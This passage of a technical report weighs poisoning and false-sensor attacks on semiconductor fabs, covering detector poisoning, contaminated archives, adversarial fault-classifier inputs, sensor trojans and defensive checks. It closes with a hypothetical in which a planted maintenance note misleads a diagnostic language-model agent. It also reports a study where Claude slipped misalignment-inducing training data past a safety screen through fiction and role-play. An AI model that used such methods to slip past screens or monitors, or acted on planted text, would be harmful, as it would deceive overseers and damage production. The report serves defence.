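D is the original training data, P is the poison and A is the set of false readings the attacker plans to send. The network's internal settings are w, and E is its total error in rebuilding a set of readings. In the first condition, the software retrains the network by picking the settings w\* that best fit the old data and the poison together. The attacker can influence w\* only through P. The function s is the alarm score and τ is its threshold, so the second condition keeps the poison from raising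 an alarm. The third keeps V, a set of genuine normal readings, from raising alarms, because a sudden run of false alarms would make an engineer suspicious.

To calculate s, the detector finds the largest error on any sensor at each moment, then takes the smallest of these over a short window. It raises an alarm only if the error stays above τ for the whole window. This prevents a brief spike from causing a false alarm, but it also lets an attacker exceed τ without triggering the alarm, as long as the error drops to τ or below at least once in every window.

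The researchers tried two ways of solving the problem. The simpler one starts from normal readings and moves towards the planned false readings in the largest steps that raise no alarm, retraining the detector after each step. The other works backwards through the training process to calculate how a change in the poisoned data would alter the trained detector. In both, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains.

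The tests used recordings from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, including seven attacks that falsified a tank's water level. Against a detector that looked at only two moments at a time, the simpler method hid all seven attacks, and six of them took no more than three batches of poison. Against a detector that looked at 30 moments, the simpler method hid six attacks, using between 5 and 39 batches, while the other method failed on three of the seven. On artificial wave signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poison as there was original training data.

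A false value was also easier to hide inside the sensor's normal range. On waves that ran from −0.5 to 0.5, the backward method hid a false rise of up to 0.9 when the true signal was at its lowest point, but no more than 0.4 at its highest. In a fab, a temperature that no healthy chamber reaches would likewise be hard to pass off as normal, while one that would be normal at another stage of the recipe might be easier.

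### The earlier paper that found the opposite

A year earlier, two of the same researchers had tested the same two methods on data from the same testbed and concluded that such detectors are hard to poison (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020, *Can't Boil This Frog*). They tried ten recorded attacks and could not hide any of them at full size. After shrinking the false readings, they could get four past the detector. Giving the detector two more related signals then stopped three of those, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

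Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks. In the 2020 recordings, most false values lay far outside anything the detector had seen. In one attack, the false water level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. For the 2021 paper, the researchers did not know the true water levels during the recorded attacks, so they simulated attacks by making similar changes to normal data. The largest change equalled the width of the sensor's normal range. The researchers also dropped three attacks on pressure and flow sensors.

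The choice of signals does not fully explain the different results. For two of the attacks, the detectors in both papers used the same four signals, yet the poisoning failed in 2020 and succeeded in 2021 with one or two batches against the detector that looked at two moments. The most likely reason is that the two papers used different methods to make the attacks.

The alarm threshold matters in both papers. The standard setting was 0.2, but Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower it to 0.05 on the testbed's data without causing false alarms, so some of their attacks succeeded against a detector that was much looser than it needed to be. Together, the papers suggest that poisoning can hide small or gradual changes from a loosely tuned detector, but has much more trouble hiding large ones from a strict detector that monitors many related signals.

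An attacker trying to lower a fab's yield unnoticed would want small, gradual changes. But the attacker would face obstacles that these tests left out. The methods were too slow to run in real time, and nobody tried them on running equipment. While the poisoning is under way, other changes in the process can undo its effect. A fab's thickness and line-width measurements may also contradict the false sensor readings, unless the attacker falsifies those measurements too.

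Real examples of this kind of attack are scarce. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) points to an intruder who reached the control panel of the water plant at Oldsmar, Florida, and tried to change values to dangerous levels. That was direct tampering rather than slow corruption of a model's training data.

### Contaminated archives

Instead of retraining its detector continually, a fab can build it from stored records that engineers have selected. This prevents gradual poisoning through retraining, but the stored records may already contain bad data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Ontario Tech University, compared how 11 detectors performed when trained on such data, again using records from the Singapore water testbed.

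The team trained each detector on normal operation and then contaminated the training data by 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent. They added records of real attacks at random, added the attack records that most resembled average normal operation, or added slight noise to normal records. In a plant, attack records could end up among the normal ones through a missing label, carelessly merged files or malice.

The table shows results for nine of the detectors. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and raises few false alarms. The last column shows the largest drop in F1 under any contaminated condition.

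| Detector | How it judges a reading | Attacks missed, clean data | F1, clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence autoencoder | Rebuilds 30 moments at a time | 20% | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its neighbourhood is | 14% | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Measures angles to nearby records | 20% | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Rebuilds one moment at a time | 20% | 0.867 | 0.302 |
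| Nearest neighbours | Measures distance to the fifth-closest record | 23% | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Draws a boundary around normal data | 29% | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Fits the main patterns in the data | 31% | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | Looks at how common each value is | 34% | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Tests how easily random splits isolate it | 42% | 0.733 | 0.000 |

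The five detectors that did best on clean data had the largest drops in score. With 1 per cent of random attack records, the sequence autoencoder fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, and the three that depend on nearby records fell further. Those three score each reading by its similarity to stored examples, so a few stored attacks make later attacks look familiar. The more stable detectors summarise the data as a whole, and a few bad records hardly change the summary.

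The main training pool held roughly 277,000 normal records at one per second, so 1 per cent of it is about 46 minutes of data. A fab could exceed that by accident if it merged one bad shift into its archive.

Noise added to normal records did little harm, but the team tested only one strength of noise, and random noise is much milder than a coordinated false signal. They also did not optimise the poison as Kravchik and colleagues did, so a capable attacker might do more damage to the stable detectors than the table shows. However, the added records were recognisable attacks, so a fab that ran its existing detector over an archive before using it would probably remove many of them.

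### Training a model with partners

Chip companies could also train a model together through federated learning, and a dishonest partner could submit model updates based on poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested such attacks under conditions they considered realistic. For groups of up to about a hundred organisations, they found data poisoning "completely ineffective", even when the server simply averaged everyone's contributions. In systems with thousands or more participants, poisoned data from 0.1 per cent of them reduced accuracy on one image test from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent. Limiting how much data each participant could contribute was a highly effective defence.

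Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to make a model worse in general, which a fab would notice when it measured the model's accuracy. The hotspot insider wants a model that works well except when a particular shape appears. The study deliberately left out hidden triggers like this one, so it gives little reassurance about them.

Their cap on contributions would still be worth copying. A fab could limit the share of training data that comes from any one designer, machine or supplier. This would help most against attacks that need a lot of poisoned data, and less against the hotspot attack, which succeeded with very little.

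### How much the controls help

**Signed provenance records** show which person or machine produced each training record, and the digital signature exposes any later alteration. They would help against an intruder who edits stored readings, one of the two kinds of contamination that the Ontario Tech team set out to imitate, but not against the other, in which genuine records of an attack end up in the wrong file. The hotspot insider's layouts would also pass, because the insider really did make them, and so would false readings that a tampered sensor signs correctly. Once someone discovered the poisoning, the fab could use the provenance records to find and remove everything from that person or sensor, whereas without them it might have to discard the whole dataset.

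A **protected reference set** is a collection of checked examples that nobody who supplies training data can change. The Ontario Tech study in effect had one, because the researchers set every detector's alarm threshold using clean, labelled data. Its results may therefore be better than a plant would get if contamination had also reached those data.

The contents of the test set matter as much as its protection. Kravchik and colleagues' attacker avoids causing false alarms on normal data, so a test on normal readings alone would miss the poisoning. The set should also include known faults, which a poisoned detector may no longer flag. The hotspot trigger is harder to catch, because the defender cannot include a shape that only the attacker knows.

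Reference data work better against slow drift. In the pressure example, suppose the software rejects any update that moves the average more than 1 unit from the value an engineer last approved. The attacker then has to stop after five lots, and the detector never accepts a reading more than 3 units above the original level. Genuine wear would also reach this limit, so an engineer would have to find out whether wear or an attack had caused the drift.

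**Approval before retraining.** Kravchik and colleagues assumed that the software retrains only on data that raised no alarm, and their poisoned data passed this automatic filter. A person who compares the new data with data from several months earlier is more likely to notice a steady drift in one direction. Retraining less often also gives the attacker fewer steps in which to shift the model.

Software can help the reviewer. Kuppa and Le-Khac designed a drift detector to catch attackers who imitate natural change. It checks how close each new sample is to the known classes, and whether a group of new samples has the same distribution as the known class. They found it accurate and robust, but tested it only on computer-network and web data. A fab has an advantage because it can measure wafers to confirm that a process has really changed.

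Recent work on language models gives a reason not to rely on automatic screening alone. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's model Claude write training data intended to make a small research model misbehave, and let it practise against a safety screen. After enough attempts, Claude got data past the screen, mostly by writing fiction and role-play. Sensor traces can't be disguised as fiction or role-play, so the result applies more directly to a fab that trains a language model on its own reports. With either kind of data, an attacker who can test it against the screen repeatedly has a large advantage, so the fab should keep the screen private and investigate repeated rejections from one source.

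The Ontario Tech results support using principal component analysis or the support vector machine, which lost little accuracy and trained quickly. But both missed about three in ten attacks even with clean data, compared with two in ten for the sequence autoencoder. A fab could run a stable detector beside a more accurate one and investigate when they disagree.

Kravchik and colleagues found some support for using two detectors. In one test on artificial signals, poisoning took 8 batches against a detector that covered 2 points in time and 5 batches against one that covered 22. It took 62 batches when either detector could raise the alarm. Having a single detector cover longer stretches of time also helped, and its F1 score on the testbed's attacks fell only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. These measures have small drawbacks, and a stricter alarm threshold may have none.

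To protect hotspot networks against a single unknown insider, Liu and colleagues proposed training an ensemble of detectors, and they reported a promising reduction in the attack's success. An ensemble should help most if its detectors learn from different designers' layouts, since one insider could then poison the training data of only some of them.

**Data augmentation** has the best result of any control here, the fall from 84 per cent to about zero for hotspots. It depends on the simulator, which can give the true label for any new layout. For virtual metrology, a fab would need a reliable process model or test wafers to find out how thick a film would have been at a slightly different chamber pressure, so the method would cost much more.

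Adding clean data without such care may even backfire. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data could cause poison with little effect by itself to create a hidden trigger in small models. The hotspot defence probably avoids this because it produces examples that contain the trigger but have the opposite label. Ordinary clean examples lack the trigger, and might only make it easier for a model to learn what distinguishes the poisoned ones.

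**Rollback.** A fab that keeps earlier models and their training data can return to a version from before the attack. This works well after a sudden change, but slow poisoning makes it hard to identify the last clean version, and provenance records may be the only way to find it. An old model may also no longer suit the machine. Kravchik and colleagues cite a case in which the water testbed had changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the earlier one was useless on the later one. If this happened in a fab, engineers would have to rebuild the model from trusted recent data and measure more wafers in the meantime.

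## Are false sensor readings caught before they ruin wafers?

Large or sudden errors are usually caught. A small, constant error is much harder to catch, because run-to-run control keeps adjusting the machine until the reported measurements look right. Catching it generally requires a measurement the attacker cannot also falsify. The evidence comes from arithmetic, simulations of fab processes and experiments in other industries. None of the studies describes an attack on a working fab.

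Poisoned data cause no harm until someone trains a model on them, whereas a false reading can spoil the next wafer.

### An error that the controller hides

Suppose a deposition step has a target of 100 nanometres, a gain of 1 nanometre per second and an offset of zero, so the machine runs for 100 seconds. The controller uses λ = 0.3, and the control chart has limits at 97 and 103 nanometres. An attacker adds 2 nanometres to every reported thickness. The controller shortens the step, as if the machine had started to deposit faster.

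After n false readings, the next film is 2(1 − 0.7ⁿ) nanometres too thin. The error is 0.6 nm after one reading, 1.02 nm after two and 1.66 nm after five, and it approaches 2 nm as the false readings continue.

| Run | Deposition time (s) | True thickness (nm) | Reported thickness (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 102.00 |
| 2 | 99.40 | 99.40 | 101.40 |
| 3 | 98.98 | 98.98 | 100.98 |
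| 6 | 98.34 | 98.34 | 100.34 |
| 11 | 98.06 | 98.06 | 100.06 |

No reported value crosses the limits, and the readings soon return to target. If the attacker stopped abruptly, the readings would dip below target, to about 98 at first, because the machine would still be running the shortened step.

Real measurements vary randomly, which makes false readings a little easier to catch. If the limits are three standard deviations from the target, the first false reading has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding the upper limit. The attacker can avoid this by adding the error gradually. If the error grows by 0.2 nanometres per run for ten runs, the reported thickness averages no more than 100.65 nanometres, and the film still ends up 2 nanometres too thin.

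Fabs can add the stricter Western Electric rules, which raise an alarm for suspicious patterns inside the limits, such as eight points in a row on the same side of the target. The readings in the example would break that rule if they had no scatter, but with scatter, a low reading would usually interrupt the sequence.

The stricter rules also produce many false alarms. In *Factory-wide run-to-run process control*, an industry article from about 2000, Yelverton, Tsakalis and Stoddard wrote that a typical fab had about 2,500 charts and could expect 82 false alarms a day with two new points per chart per day and all the rules switched on. The limits alone would give about 14 a day if the data were normally distributed.

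A chart of the deposition time would show a 2-second drop that doesn't appear in the thickness chart. But the curve would look the same if the chamber had started to deposit faster, and shortening the step would then be correct. A second thickness instrument would distinguish the two cases, because it would read 98 if the first instrument's readings were false. The machine's own sensor traces would also help. A film grows faster for a reason, such as a hotter wafer or more gas, so if neither has changed, the shorter step is suspicious.

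Yelverton and colleagues also recommend limiting how far a controller can adjust a machine. If this controller could take off at most 1 second without an engineer's approval, the error would stop at 1 nanometre, although corrections for genuine drift would be subject to the same limit.

Some controllers don't use this kind of averaging. In feed-forward control, the fab measures a wafer before a step and adjusts the step to suit that wafer. If a polishing machine removes whatever exceeds the target thickness, a reading 2 nanometres too high makes it remove 2 nanometres too much from that wafer. The false reading therefore has its full effect at once, while in the example above the effect takes several runs to build up.

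Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of an attack that used false readings to hide damage. It took over the software that controlled uranium centrifuges in Iran and sent back falsified data, so the machines looked healthy to operators while they were breaking. Iran lost about a fifth of its centrifuges, by one estimate. The attackers had to know the equipment in great detail, and an attacker in a fab would probably need similar knowledge.

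### Two simulations of a fab under attack

Researchers at Arizona State University have simulated false readings in two parts of lithography. The earlier study, *Digital Twin Based Cyber-Attack Detection for Manufacturing Systems* (Sivasubramanian, Pedrielli and colleagues, 2021), had a co-author at Intel and modelled spin coating. In this step, a machine spins the wafer to spread a light-sensitive liquid into a thin, even layer. The machine sets the spin speed based on the starting thickness, which the simulated attacker falsified.

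The starting thickness was about 1,050 micrometres and the target was 60. Sivasubramanian and colleagues added random variation to the starting thickness, the speed and the final layer, and ran each case 15 times. The final thickness always stayed within 10 per cent of normal, and the results with and without an attack overlapped, especially when the false value was too low. The spin speeds overlapped less. They concluded that machine settings could reveal an attack that is not apparent from the finished product.

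The study's own formula gives a reason for caution about the size of this effect. It can be rearranged as

1/h² = 1/h₀² + 4ρW²τ/(3μ)

where h₀ is the starting thickness, h the final thickness, W the spin speed, τ the spin time, ρ the liquid's density and μ its viscosity. With these numbers, the term 1/h₀² makes up only about 0.3 per cent of the total, so the starting thickness hardly matters. A starting value falsified by 10 per cent would change both the speed and the final layer by about 0.03 per cent, far less than the random scatter. Either the false values were very large or much of the difference between the plots was chance. The general idea of watching the machine's settings is sound, but the deposition example supports it better than this simulation does.

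A second, more detailed study, *A Testing Based Approach for Security Analysis of Smart Semiconductor Systems* (Dodge, Pedrielli and Jevtić, 2023), simulated the software that assigns lots and masks (or reticles, the plates that carry circuit patterns) to lithography machines, which cost $100 million to $200 million each. The attacker could not damage equipment or wafers, but could make a machine's queue appear full or a mask appear unavailable. The software then sent lots elsewhere or started unnecessary mask changes.

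The first system tested had 2 machines and 27 masks. False mask status was easy to notice, and even infrequent attacks on the masks for a single product pushed more than 10 per cent of lots outside the control limits for cycle time, the time a lot takes to get through the system. False queue status caused similar delays with fewer alarms.

They then moved to 10 machines and 45 masks. An evolutionary algorithm tried up to 75 attack schedules at a time, kept the best and varied them, looking for one that added 3,500 seconds (nearly an hour, or about 6 per cent) to the average cycle time with as few alarms as possible. All 15 searches found a schedule that worked. On average, 8.3 per cent of lots fell outside the limits, against a target of 5 per cent.

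Dodge and colleagues describe this as more than 90 per cent undetectable, but that figure is the share of lots that raise no alarm, and the attack as a whole is easier to detect. If the limits normally flag 5 per cent of lots by chance, the extra alarms would become clear after about 400 lots. The average cycle time would reveal the attack sooner. If cycle times are normally distributed, a rise in alarms from 5 to 8.3 per cent means that the typical cycle time has shifted by about half a standard deviation, which the average of 40 lots would show clearly. A real fab would need more lots than these estimates suggest, because lots that wait in the same queues are not independent.

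The attack would also be harder to plan in a real fab. Lithography areas can have thousands of masks, and the researchers think the search might then become computationally intractable. The simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls the scheduling software's data. A fab could check for this attack by comparing the reported queue with the lots physically at the machine. The fab would lose time and output, but the wafers would stay good.

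### Misleading the software that looks for faults

An attacker can also, without changing the recipe, alter the readings that a fault detector or prediction model receives. The attacker may want to hide a real fault, or to make healthy equipment look faulty so that the fab stops it.

Researchers often test this on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 measured and controlled variables. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) let an attacker change only one variable in each sample. The attacker could see the classifier's answers but knew nothing about its internal workings. The neural network classifier, which had to tell apart normal operation and 21 fault types, was right 75.8 per cent of the time before any attack.

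Shifting one variable by 10 per cent of its value changed the network's answer for 36.5 per cent of the samples it had classified correctly. A 20 per cent shift changed 62.6 per cent. Some variables were far easier to exploit than others, and the faults that were already hard for the network to recognise were the easiest to disguise. The attack also selected variables in an order that kept the altered samples close to the originals on the simplified two- and three-dimensional plots engineers use to view such data, so an engineer would probably miss the change.

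A weak classifier made the attack easier. On a second dataset, with 1,941 records of surface defects on steel plates, the classifiers were mostly more accurate and the attack succeeded less often. Zhuo and colleagues then trained the network on examples with small changes to its most sensitive variables. This made the attack succeed less often and raised ordinary accuracy by 0.63 percentage points, but it protected less well against larger shifts than the usual method of training on examples with every variable altered.

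Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, used a larger version of the same simulated plant and let the attacker change all 52 signals. One of their networks was 89 per cent accurate. Its accuracy fell to 60 per cent when the attacker shifted every reading by just 0.015 standard deviations in the direction that most increased the network's error. Random shifts of the same size had no effect. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary sensor noise and still fail against a much smaller deliberate change.

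An attacker without the original network could train a substitute on the original's inputs and outputs and design the changes against the substitute, which worked about as well. However, the network read 32 moments at a time, so the attacker had to alter 1,664 values for each decision. Someone with that much control over a machine's data could simply replay a recording of a healthy run.

Training a second network on a wide range of altered examples protected it against many attacks but cut its accuracy on clean data from 0.90 to 0.77. In a fab, that drop would mean more missed faults and false stops every day to guard against a rare attack. A better compromise was to combine altered examples with rounding each reading to one of 256 levels. This kept accuracy at 0.89 and protected against most of the attacks, but not against strong versions of the most powerful one.

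Some models also fail more than others. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021), the same small change left one kind of maintenance model with an F1 score of 0.52 and another with 0.99. Combining several models prevented the largest drops in score.

#### A prediction model for silicon crystals

The experiment closest to chipmaking concerns the large single crystals that manufacturers pull from molten silicon and later slice into wafers. A crystal's quality depends on the ratio of the pulling speed to the temperature gradient where the solid meets the melt. Instruments cannot measure this ratio reliably for long in the heat, so a soft sensor (a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from easier measurements) predicts it from eight variables, such as heater power and crystal diameter. Virtual metrology does much the same for wafers.

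Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, trained a deep-learning soft sensor on 10,000 records and attacked it with inputs designed against a substitute model. They compared four attack methods and two defences. The table gives the soft sensor's average error in thousandths.

| Input | Undefended | Trained on altered data | New training method |
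|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Attack that follows past search directions (HGAA) | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Attack guided by a physical model (KGAA) | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Attack aimed directly at the output (IDAO) | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Fourth attack (RNAA) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Ordinary training on altered data nearly tripled the error on clean inputs. The new method taught the model to rely on features that clean and altered data share, and avoided that increase. But it hardly reduced the error from the fourth attack, and the researchers tested it on only 200 attacked samples from one process.

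The result matters most for physical checks. Guo and colleagues assumed that operators would compare the soft sensor's output with a model based on the physics of crystal growth, and the HGAA attack was designed to pass that check. Its false predictions were on average only 0.2 thousandths from the physical model's output but 3.1 thousandths from the true values. The physical model must therefore have been wrong by about 3 thousandths itself, more than twice the soft sensor's normal error. A more accurate physical model would leave an attacker less room to hide an error.

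#### Tampering in a working factory

Almost all these attacks change numbers in a file. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities* (2025), Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues instead physically tampered with a ventilation fan at a fibre plant in Greece during scheduled stops. They had already trained neural networks to recognise normal operation and three faults. In one test they moved the vibration sensor about 5 millimetres and turned it about 15 degrees. In others they loosened a motor bolt and a bearing cover, fitted a bearing badly and stuck a small magnet to the rotor.

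With the sensor out of place, the best network classified 50.4 per cent of the data as normal operation and 35.8 per cent as a cracked support. It classified 66.9 per cent of the data from the loose motor as a cracked support, and 68.7 per cent of the data from the badly fitted bearing as normal.

Only moving the sensor produced a false reading in the strict sense. The other four changes altered the machine itself, and some of the "wrong" answers were useful. For example, the network classified the rotor with the magnet as unbalanced 89.3 per cent of the time, which was correct. The experiment is good evidence that a small physical change can mislead a model trained on real factory data, but weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because the team modelled the changes on common maintenance mistakes.

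### Sensors that arrive already compromised

An attacker could also tamper with a sensor before the fab installs it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (*SenTrojan*, November 2026) hid small malicious changes in the analogue electronics of 14 commercial sensors. The changes did nothing until a particular light, sound, ultrasound or radio signal reached the sensor, and could then freeze the reading at a false value, let the attacker vary it, or disable the sensor. The attacker needed no access to the fab's network or software.

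Attempts to trigger the hidden behaviour worked in more than 95 per cent of trials on average. Until then, the sensors' readings stayed within about 3 per cent of those from clean sensors, and ordinary conditions never triggered the behaviour in the tests. In one temperature sensor, lengthening a wire was enough to let a radio signal shift the reading by up to 27 °C, nearly five times as far as with the short wire.

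Such tampering would be hard to detect on delivery. The researchers say a buyer could look for unusual electrical impedance or electromagnetic emissions from added components, but would need a trusted sensor for comparison, and the subtlest changes would barely show up. Functional tests can try many signals, but would probably miss a trigger that depends on a long or unusual pattern.

The threat to a fab is much less certain. The 14 sensors measured light, sound, human presence, pressure, tilt and temperature, and the team tested bench versions, mostly from a few metres or less. An attacker would have to get a modified sensor into the right machine and later send it a signal from close range. Metal housings block radio signals, opaque covers block light, and many fab sensors sit inside closed equipment. An attacker who controls a supplier, though, could use this route to avoid every check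 on network traffic.

### What each check catches

The usual tests can be roughly ranked from those an attacker can evade easily to those that require control of separate equipment to evade. Authentication comes last because it protects the other checks.

A range check, which is easy to run, rejects values that are impossible or far from normal. Yelverton and colleagues' control software tested whether incoming measurements fell within set guidelines, and they note that a controller can ignore isolated extreme points. Range checks catch broken sensors and crude attacks but miss the 2-nanometre error. They would also have missed the one-variable attack, because every altered value stayed within the range found in the data.

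A rate-of-change check would catch a sudden large error, but not an attacker who adds 0.2 nanometres per run, because those steps are smaller than the normal scatter. The check should also flag readings that vary too little, such as a frozen signal, since real sensors fluctuate slightly. A replayed recording of an earlier run would fluctuate normally, so a fab would also have to look for exact repeats.

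If a fab compares its sensors with each other, an attacker has to falsify several signals consistently. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, similarly recommends comparing a factory camera's result with readings such as torque, pressure or barcodes, and sending any mismatch to a person.

Experiments on water-treatment data have had mixed results on how well detectors catch false sensor readings. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), an attacker who could alter several sensors pushed the detector's errors below the alarm level on all of them, though sensor noise defeated some attempts. In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), the attacker could hide a false water level when the detector modelled that signal alone, but when it modelled two signals,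 the altered input lost its intended physical effect.

Whether a fab catches false readings depends mainly on how many related signals the attacker can change while still doing harm. A fab can make false readings harder to hide by comparing sensors that do not share a weak point. Two thermometers from one supplier may contain the same hidden change, and two from different suppliers may still send their readings through the same controller. Matching readings are much better evidence of the true temperature if the sensors differ in supplier, measurement method and data path.

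Engineers can use a physical model to compare a reading with the value implied by the rest of the process. *Virtual Sensor Based Fault Detection and Classification on a Plasma Etch Reactor* (Sofge, 2007) describes an early example on a real chipmaking machine. The project estimated the recipe settings from the machine's sensors, the light from its plasma and its radio-frequency power. A difference between the estimated and intended settings suggested that the machine was not following the recipe. The method was meant to find faults, and nobody tested it against an attacker.

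Virtual metrology can do the same for thickness. The model for Intel's deposition process explained about 72 per cent of the variation, so its typical error was about half the normal scatter. If a fab had a model that accurate for the 100-nanometre film, and the normal scatter was 1 nanometre, a false offset of 2 nanometres would stand out on a single wafer. Detecting an offset of 0.5 nanometres would require averaging about nine wafers.

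This works only while the model is independent of the false readings. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists process drift among the main difficulties of virtual metrology, so fabs need to keep updating these models. If a fab keeps updating the model with falsified measurements, the model will learn the false offset and its predictions will match the measurements again. A frozen copy of the model from before the suspected attack would avoid this for a while.

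Independent metrology is the strongest check on the reading itself. In the deposition example, a second instrument would show 98 nanometres however well the attacker had hidden the error on the first. The second instrument should have its own data path and preferably come from a different supplier. Remeasuring adds cost and delay, and a fab that remeasures one lot in ten may process up to 250 wafers before the next comparison.

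An attacker who knows which wafers the fab will measure can spoil the others. *Quality Control Tools for Cyber-Physical Security of Production Systems* (Elhabashy, 2018) argues that attackers can design around standard quality control and proposes random sampling as a second line of defence. In one of its examples, a chart of sample averages missed an attack that a chart of the spread within each sample would have caught. A constant error of 2 nanometres would not change the spread, so the fab would still need the second instrument to catch it.

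Authentication would stop an intruder on the network from adding 2 nanometres to a measurement as it travels from the instrument to the controller, but it would not stop someone from tampering with the instrument itself. SEMI argues that equipment security needs ongoing verification after delivery, because service laptops, remote access and software updates can all be used to alter the equipment. Such checks would make it harder to tamper with the inside of the machine, but they could still miss a hidden change in a sensor's analogue circuit.

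Adding checks produces more alarms. If two independent checks each raise a false alarm on 0.27 per cent of readings, a fab with 5,000 readings a day would get about 27 false alarms a day. If it stopped a lot only when both checks flagged the same reading, it would get about one false stop a month, but an attacker would then need to fool only one check. A sensible compromise is to stop the lot when both checks flag a reading and send single alarms to a daily review that looks for patterns. Software, including an AI agent, could sort those alarms, but it would be working from the same suspect readings.

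### Attack, drift or miscalibration?

An attacker can make a sensor look badly calibrated by adding a constant bias to its readings. In the deposition example, a metrology instrument that has drifted by 2 nanometres gives the same readings as one whose output someone is falsifying by the same amount. Sivasubramanian and colleagues write that a fab can easily distinguish an attack from miscalibration because miscalibration produces a constant bias, but they did not test this. Yelverton and colleagues treat drifting metrology instruments, operator mistakes and bad wafers as normal causes of faulty measurements, so a fab will usually suspect those before an attack.

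Comparing several pieces of evidence narrows the possibilities. The table applies when one instrument measures films from several chambers, the controllers have settled, and the reported thickness is back at 100 nanometres in every case.

| Cause | Deposition time | Second instrument | Other chambers measured by the first instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chamber really deposits faster | 2 s shorter | 100 nm | Normal |
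| The first instrument reads 2 nm too high | 2 s shorter | 98 nm | Also too thin |
| An attacker falsifies readings from this chamber only | 2 s shorter | 98 nm | Normal |
| An attacker falsifies all of the instrument's readings | 2 s shorter | 98 nm | Also too thin |

An error confined to one chamber or product is hard to explain by miscalibration, because a miscalibrated instrument should misread every film of the same type. An error in all the readings could come from either miscalibration or tampering. The fab can then compare the reading stored in the instrument with the one the controller received. If they differ, a software fault or an attacker changed the value on the way. If they match, the problem lies in the instrument, and an engineer can measure a reference wafer of known thickness. A careful attacker might falsify only the readings from production wafers and leave those from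 reference wafers alone, but this would be a strong sign of tampering once the second instrument exposed the difference.

The fibre plant experiment shows that physical evidence may never settle whether a false reading was deliberate, because a sensor that someone moved on purpose looks the same as one that a technician refitted badly. Access logs, service records and the time when the error began may then be better evidence than the readings.

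A fab can protect its wafers before it knows why an instrument's readings look wrong. It can hold the affected lots, remeasure them and stop the controller from using the instrument. But it needs to know the cause to repair the problem correctly. Suppose engineers blame miscalibration and adjust the instrument down by 2 nanometres, when an attacker is actually adding 2 nanometres to its readings on the network. The readings will be right until the attacker stops. Then they will be 2 nanometres too low, and the controller will start to make the films too thick.

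## Do language-model agents create new ways in?

Yes, because a language-model agent works from text as well as numbers, so anyone who can write something it reads may be able to influence what it concludes or does. The harm depends mostly on what the agent can do without approval. The measurements come from office and software tasks, synthetic industrial documents and simulated plants, not from working fabs.

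Fabs usually have no automatic check for false sentences in maintenance logs, whereas a false thickness reading has to get past range checks, control charts and other instruments.

### What an agent reads, remembers and uses

A virtual metrology model takes a fixed list of numbers, such as temperatures and pressures, and returns a predicted thickness. Unlike that model, a language-model agent can consult a manual, recall last week's fault and order a repair. Its input may include technicians' notes, alarm messages, suppliers' manuals and repair tickets.

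Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*, trace the security problem to agents picking many of their documents and tools while they work. Nobody can list all of these beforehand, whereas developers of ordinary software choose its components in advance and can check them before anyone runs the program. An attacker therefore needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the model, its instructions or its servers.

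Research systems for chipmaking already take in this kind of material. The agents that Kaushik describes receive alarms, process readings and recipe parameters through SECS/GEM, the protocol that every major equipment maker supports, and use them to reason about causes. *VPEvolve* (2026) goes further, combining manuals, memory and tools to write the instructions for software that alters a mask pattern so that the shapes print correctly. (Engineers call these instructions a recipe too, but they are not machine settings.) A language model reads process manuals and earlier results, edits the instructions and runs a commercial tool to measure the effect. The system stores lessons from each trial to guide later ones. Its researchers tested it on a benchmark built from free 45-nanometre design rules, not in a fab.

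### A false maintenance note: a hypothetical case

Suppose a deposition chamber starts growing film more slowly because its gas controller delivers less gas than it reports. The run-to-run controller lengthens the step from 100 to 106 seconds to keep the film at 100 nanometres, and an engineer asks a diagnostic agent why. An attacker with a contractor's account has noticed the same drift and added a note to the maintenance log. According to the note, a replacement temperature sensor reads 6 °C too high, so the chamber is running cold and its setting should be raised by 6 °C.

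The note is false but fits the symptom, because a cold chamber would also slow film growth. If the fab raises the temperature, the film grows faster, the step returns to about 100 seconds and the change appears to have worked. But the film now forms with too little gas in a chamber that is too hot, which could change its stress or composition. A thickness chart would not show either change.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
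|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker writes the note | The log accepts it from any valid account | Accept notes only from the person who did the job, and compare them with the parts record, which shows no new sensor |
| 2. The agent retrieves the note | The note enters the model's input beside the engineer's question | Attach the author and date to each text, and leave out notes that nobody has confirmed |
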